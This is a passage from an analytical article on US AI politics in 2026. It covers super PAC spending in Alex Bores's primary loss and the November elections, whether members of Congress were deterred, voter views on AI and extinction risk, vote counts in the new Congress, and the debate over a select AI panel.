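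Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, on 23 June. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35 percent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Think Big had spent $8.16 million against Bores, and the Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $15.03 million for him. Some earlier articles put the Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending at $13.2 million, which matches an October count, while Transformer's total is from December.

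The super PAC You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, also spent $3.3 million for Bores, and DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people in the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher. In total, Bores had about $21 million of outside support, while Lasher benefited from about $18 million. These totals exclude the candidates' own campaign spending, but they make it hard to argue that Bores lost because the AI industry outspent his side.

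Lasher had other advantages. He was endorsed by his mentor Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and by Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he had worked. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Lasher's chance of winning at 61 percent and Bores's at 10 percent.

Being attacked seems to have helped Bores at first. That November, Weigel wrote that Bores hadn't been close to the front of a crowded field, and that becoming the industry's first target had been "a nice boost". National reporters started covering him. The attack also prompted AI safety donors to give more, so he ended up with well over twice as much outside support as Leading the Future spent against him. A poll in April had him nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

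Between November and the day before the primary, Kalshi's odds rose to 31 percent for Bores and 68 percent for Lasher, while the other candidates' combined odds fell from 29 percent to about 1 percent. Bores gained most of what they lost. His supporters could cite this as proof that the attacks backfired, and the attention may have helped him, but he may also have gained because he was the strongest alternative to Lasher. He was not the favourite on either date.

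The ads were also a poor test of what voters thought of AI safety. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Think Big's first ad criticised Bores for wanting states to regulate AI. Other ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike because of its work for immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of Leading the Future's donors. A voter who turned against Bores because of Palantir might still have liked his AI policies.

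The four-point gap was small enough that $8 million of attack advertising could have decided the race, but Bloomberg's money, Nadler's endorsement or the publicity for Bores could have mattered more. We can't know how the race would have gone without the attacks, so the defeat mainly shows that AI safety money was not enough for a well-known advocate to beat a candidate backed by local party leaders.

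Leading the Future also gained less from the result than it might have hoped. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and he had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then cancelled a planned $25 million donation to the network after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

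### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 percent) had won when NDTV Profit published the figures, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59 percent) won. The difference looks like a clear victory for the industry.

But a donor can get a high win rate by backing likely winners. Suppose a committee supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. About 41 of the 48 should win even if its ads persuade nobody. Now suppose another committee backs 17 candidates who would each have a 45 percent chance without its help, and ten of them win. Seven or eight would probably have won anyway, so the committee may have gained two seats despite its much lower win rate.

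Those probabilities are invented, but Leading the Future did favour safe seats. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes its support for Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both frontrunners endorsed by President Trump. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, an investigative news site, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to competitive general elections. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections, less than a third of it in races that analysts considered competitive.

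Concentrating on primaries made sense because the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat, and ads can change more votes when all the candidates belong to the same party. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, almost no effect on whom people voted for in general elections, but could have an effect in primaries. So some of Leading the Future's safe-seat winners may owe it their nominations. Identifying them would require studying the primaries rather than the November results.

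The network did badly in competitive general elections. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Reported spending on Graham by the network's committees ranges from $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) to $5.2 million (Citation Needed). The network also supported Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In April, Fox News had described Flint's district as reliably Republican.

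Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The defeat is weak evidence for that, since Democrats won in many unexpected places and Leading the Future supported Graham partly because she was already in trouble. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Those losses are also weak evidence that its spending worked, because a group that opposes Republicans in a Democratic landslide will look effective even if its spending has no effect. The landslide can't explain Gomez's defeat, however, since he lost to another candidate on the left.

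Public First put 57 percent of its reported spending on federal candidates into Bores, who lost. It also spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Florida Republican, and $740,000 against one of his primary rivals. Singer won the nomination but lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries. Both networks backed Hern, so his result does not favour either network.

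The winners' views matter more than the number of wins. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter the House after receiving help from Public First, and can draft a bill on their first day. Public First also supported Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Foushee and Maloy were already in Congress, so their support for AI safety is not evidence that campaign money creates such support.

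Several candidates backed by Leading the Future may disappoint it. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom it helped with $1.1 million, wants federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. It also supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary, seven weeks before he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which included emergency powers over dangerous models. These cases show that a super PAC can demand little from candidates after the election, although Obernolte's bill would also have given the network much of the federal override it wanted.

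### Whether members were afraid to speak

For anyone trying to persuade Congress, the most important effect of this money would be on members it never targeted. If a representative privately worries about extinction but stays silent because of what happened to Bores, the campaign against Bores has worked, though that effect won't appear in spending reports.

Opponents of the super PAC network Leading the Future say it uses its spending to intimidate people. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, said the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". According to WYSU (2026), Bores said when he conceded that the industry had set out to make people afraid but had instead learned how ready they were to push back. No member of Congress appears to have said publicly that fear of a super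 PAC made them drop a bill or avoid the subject, though a member who had done so would have little reason to admit it.

The timing is somewhat better evidence. The six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released their draft before Bores lost, and a month after his defeat all six sponsored a bill that was stricter in some ways. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same day. The House members' letter followed in September and the AI safety caucus in November.

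More members spoke up in the months after Bores lost the primary, which suggests that his defeat did not frighten many of them. But OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before both bills appeared, which gave members a strong reason to speak up that had nothing to do with the primary. Even more might have spoken up if Bores had won. Most of those who did also had safe seats or had worked on AI for years, so they were the least likely to be scared off.

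The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act may also have had little to fear from Leading the Future. The network attacked Bores over a state law, and its main aim is to stop states from writing such laws. The July bill would have overridden many of them, so a member could support safety rules for frontier models without opposing the network on its main issue. A bill that adds federal rules and leaves state laws alone would better test whether members are willing to oppose the network. Trahan's revision comes close to that, but it emerged after Democrats had won the elections.

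Votes in Congress provide little evidence of the super PACs' influence, because neither chamber has held a floor vote on a frontier AI safety bill. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws six weeks before the super PAC Leading the Future was formed. When a second attempt to pass a moratorium failed in December 2025, Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars and had already chosen its first target, but no individual member had to take the blame for the failure.

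Advocates disagree about how much the AI industry's election spending sways members of Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive advocacy group, said after a Democratic victory that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the election that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. Neither named a member whose behaviour had changed.

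Researchers could test whether super PACs deter members from supporting AI safety bills by comparing the 56 members who were leaving the House with similar colleagues seeking re-election. A super PAC can't defeat someone who isn't running, so if fear keeps members quiet, the departing members should have been more willing to co-sponsor these bills. Researchers could also compare what members did before and after the deadline for challengers to enter their primaries. Neither comparison would be perfect. Retiring members, for example, may lose interest in new bills. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

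The available evidence suggests that fear of the industry's money did not stop a growing number of members from taking public positions in the second half of 2026. There is little evidence about the winter and spring, when Leading the Future had the most money relative to its opponents and Bores was the only candidate it had made an example of. The money may still help the industry in 2027, because members who received support might return its calls. NDTV Profit points out that such access is especially useful to a group that only wants to block or weaken a bill.

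### What voters care about

Americans had become hostile to the AI industry by election day. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

Far fewer people were voting on extinction risk. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56 percent would have included voters angry about power bills as well as those afraid of superintelligence. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) credited unease about data centres with helping several Democratic winners, including Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after Fairshake had helped to defeat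 him.

Many Americans say they worry about extinction when pollsters ask. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46 percent said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on the issue and chose the questions, and people can agree with such a statement without having thought about it before or caring much about it afterwards.

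A member of Congress can safely ignore a view that 64 percent of voters hold if none of them would switch parties over it. Just before the election, HR NEWS reported that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. That seems to conflict with the exit poll, but part of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. More people will call AI a major factor when a pollster mentions it than will pick it from a long list that includes prices and health care.

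Concern about data centres could still help advocates, because it gives members a reason to oppose companies that they used to court. It could also let members satisfy voters without addressing extinction risk. A law that made data centres pay for their own electricity would address complaints about bills, but companies would keep training the same models. A moratorium on building data centres might slow frontier development by limiting computing power, but only as long as developers couldn't build elsewhere.

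The election may also have weakened the argument about beating China. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that this message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to", though she was talking about voters' reaction to data centres. Members of Congress who hear the same argument in a classified briefing may find it more persuasive than voters did.

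At least one prominent winner talked about extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own technology might wipe out humanity. He used the warning to criticize the wealth and hypocrisy of technology executives. Most voters may have encountered the idea of extinction in this form, and a senator who uses it this way may or may not vote to limit what companies can build.

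### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. They will be able to schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and bring a bill to the House floor without Republican help, which supporters of AI safety rules could not count on in 2025 or 2026. They will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster.

Four Republican votes look possible for a modest bill. Josh Hawley has co-written one that would make developers submit to government evaluation, and John Kennedy tried to pass a kill switch requirement in September. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes, and that anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. He was right about the 60-vote rule, which also protects his donors by making regulation harder to pass.

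A presidential veto is a much bigger problem, because Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override it. The AI safety caucus started with eight House Republicans, so even if all of them returned in January and voted to override, supporters would need about 23 more.

These numbers also hold only if every Democrat agrees. Each Democrat who defects raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta of California, who stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in any federal law. A bill strict enough to satisfy Casar and Ansari would probably lose some moderate Democrats, and a bill that overrides state laws would lose others on the left.

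President Trump could sign a bill or accept AI rules as part of a must-pass bill. Supporters would then need four Republican senators instead of eleven. The midterms therefore changed what Democrats can investigate and propose more than what they can enact, unless the president changes his position or enough Republicans decide that defending it is too politically damaging.

### The dispute over a select panel

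Democrats first have to decide who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, which some of his incoming committee leaders opposed. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint House-Senate committee on AI. He also challenged Chuck Schumer for leader of the Senate Democrats but lost on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer, who ran the AI forums in 2023, has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

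The June draft on AI overlapped with the work of as many as eight House committees, and few of them have staff who understand frontier models. A special panel could hire experts, keep them for two years and question companies in depth. Advocates could brief one office instead of as many as eight.

The House has usually given such panels little power to make law. Its climate committee, created in 2019, could hold hearings and recommend legislation but could not approve bills or issue subpoenas. The panel on competition with China, created in 2023, cannot send bills to the floor either. An AI panel on either model would still depend on the committee leaders who don't want it to advance its proposals. If it spent a year on a report, those leaders could reasonably say they were waiting for its findings.

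Subpoena power probably matters most for extinction risk, because the companies hold the best evidence of how their models behave in internal tests. Existing committees can already issue subpoenas, and Democratic leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip policy. An obvious compromise would be to create a panel with its own subpoena power and an early deadline, and leave legislation to the existing committees. Jeffries had not announced such a panel by early December.
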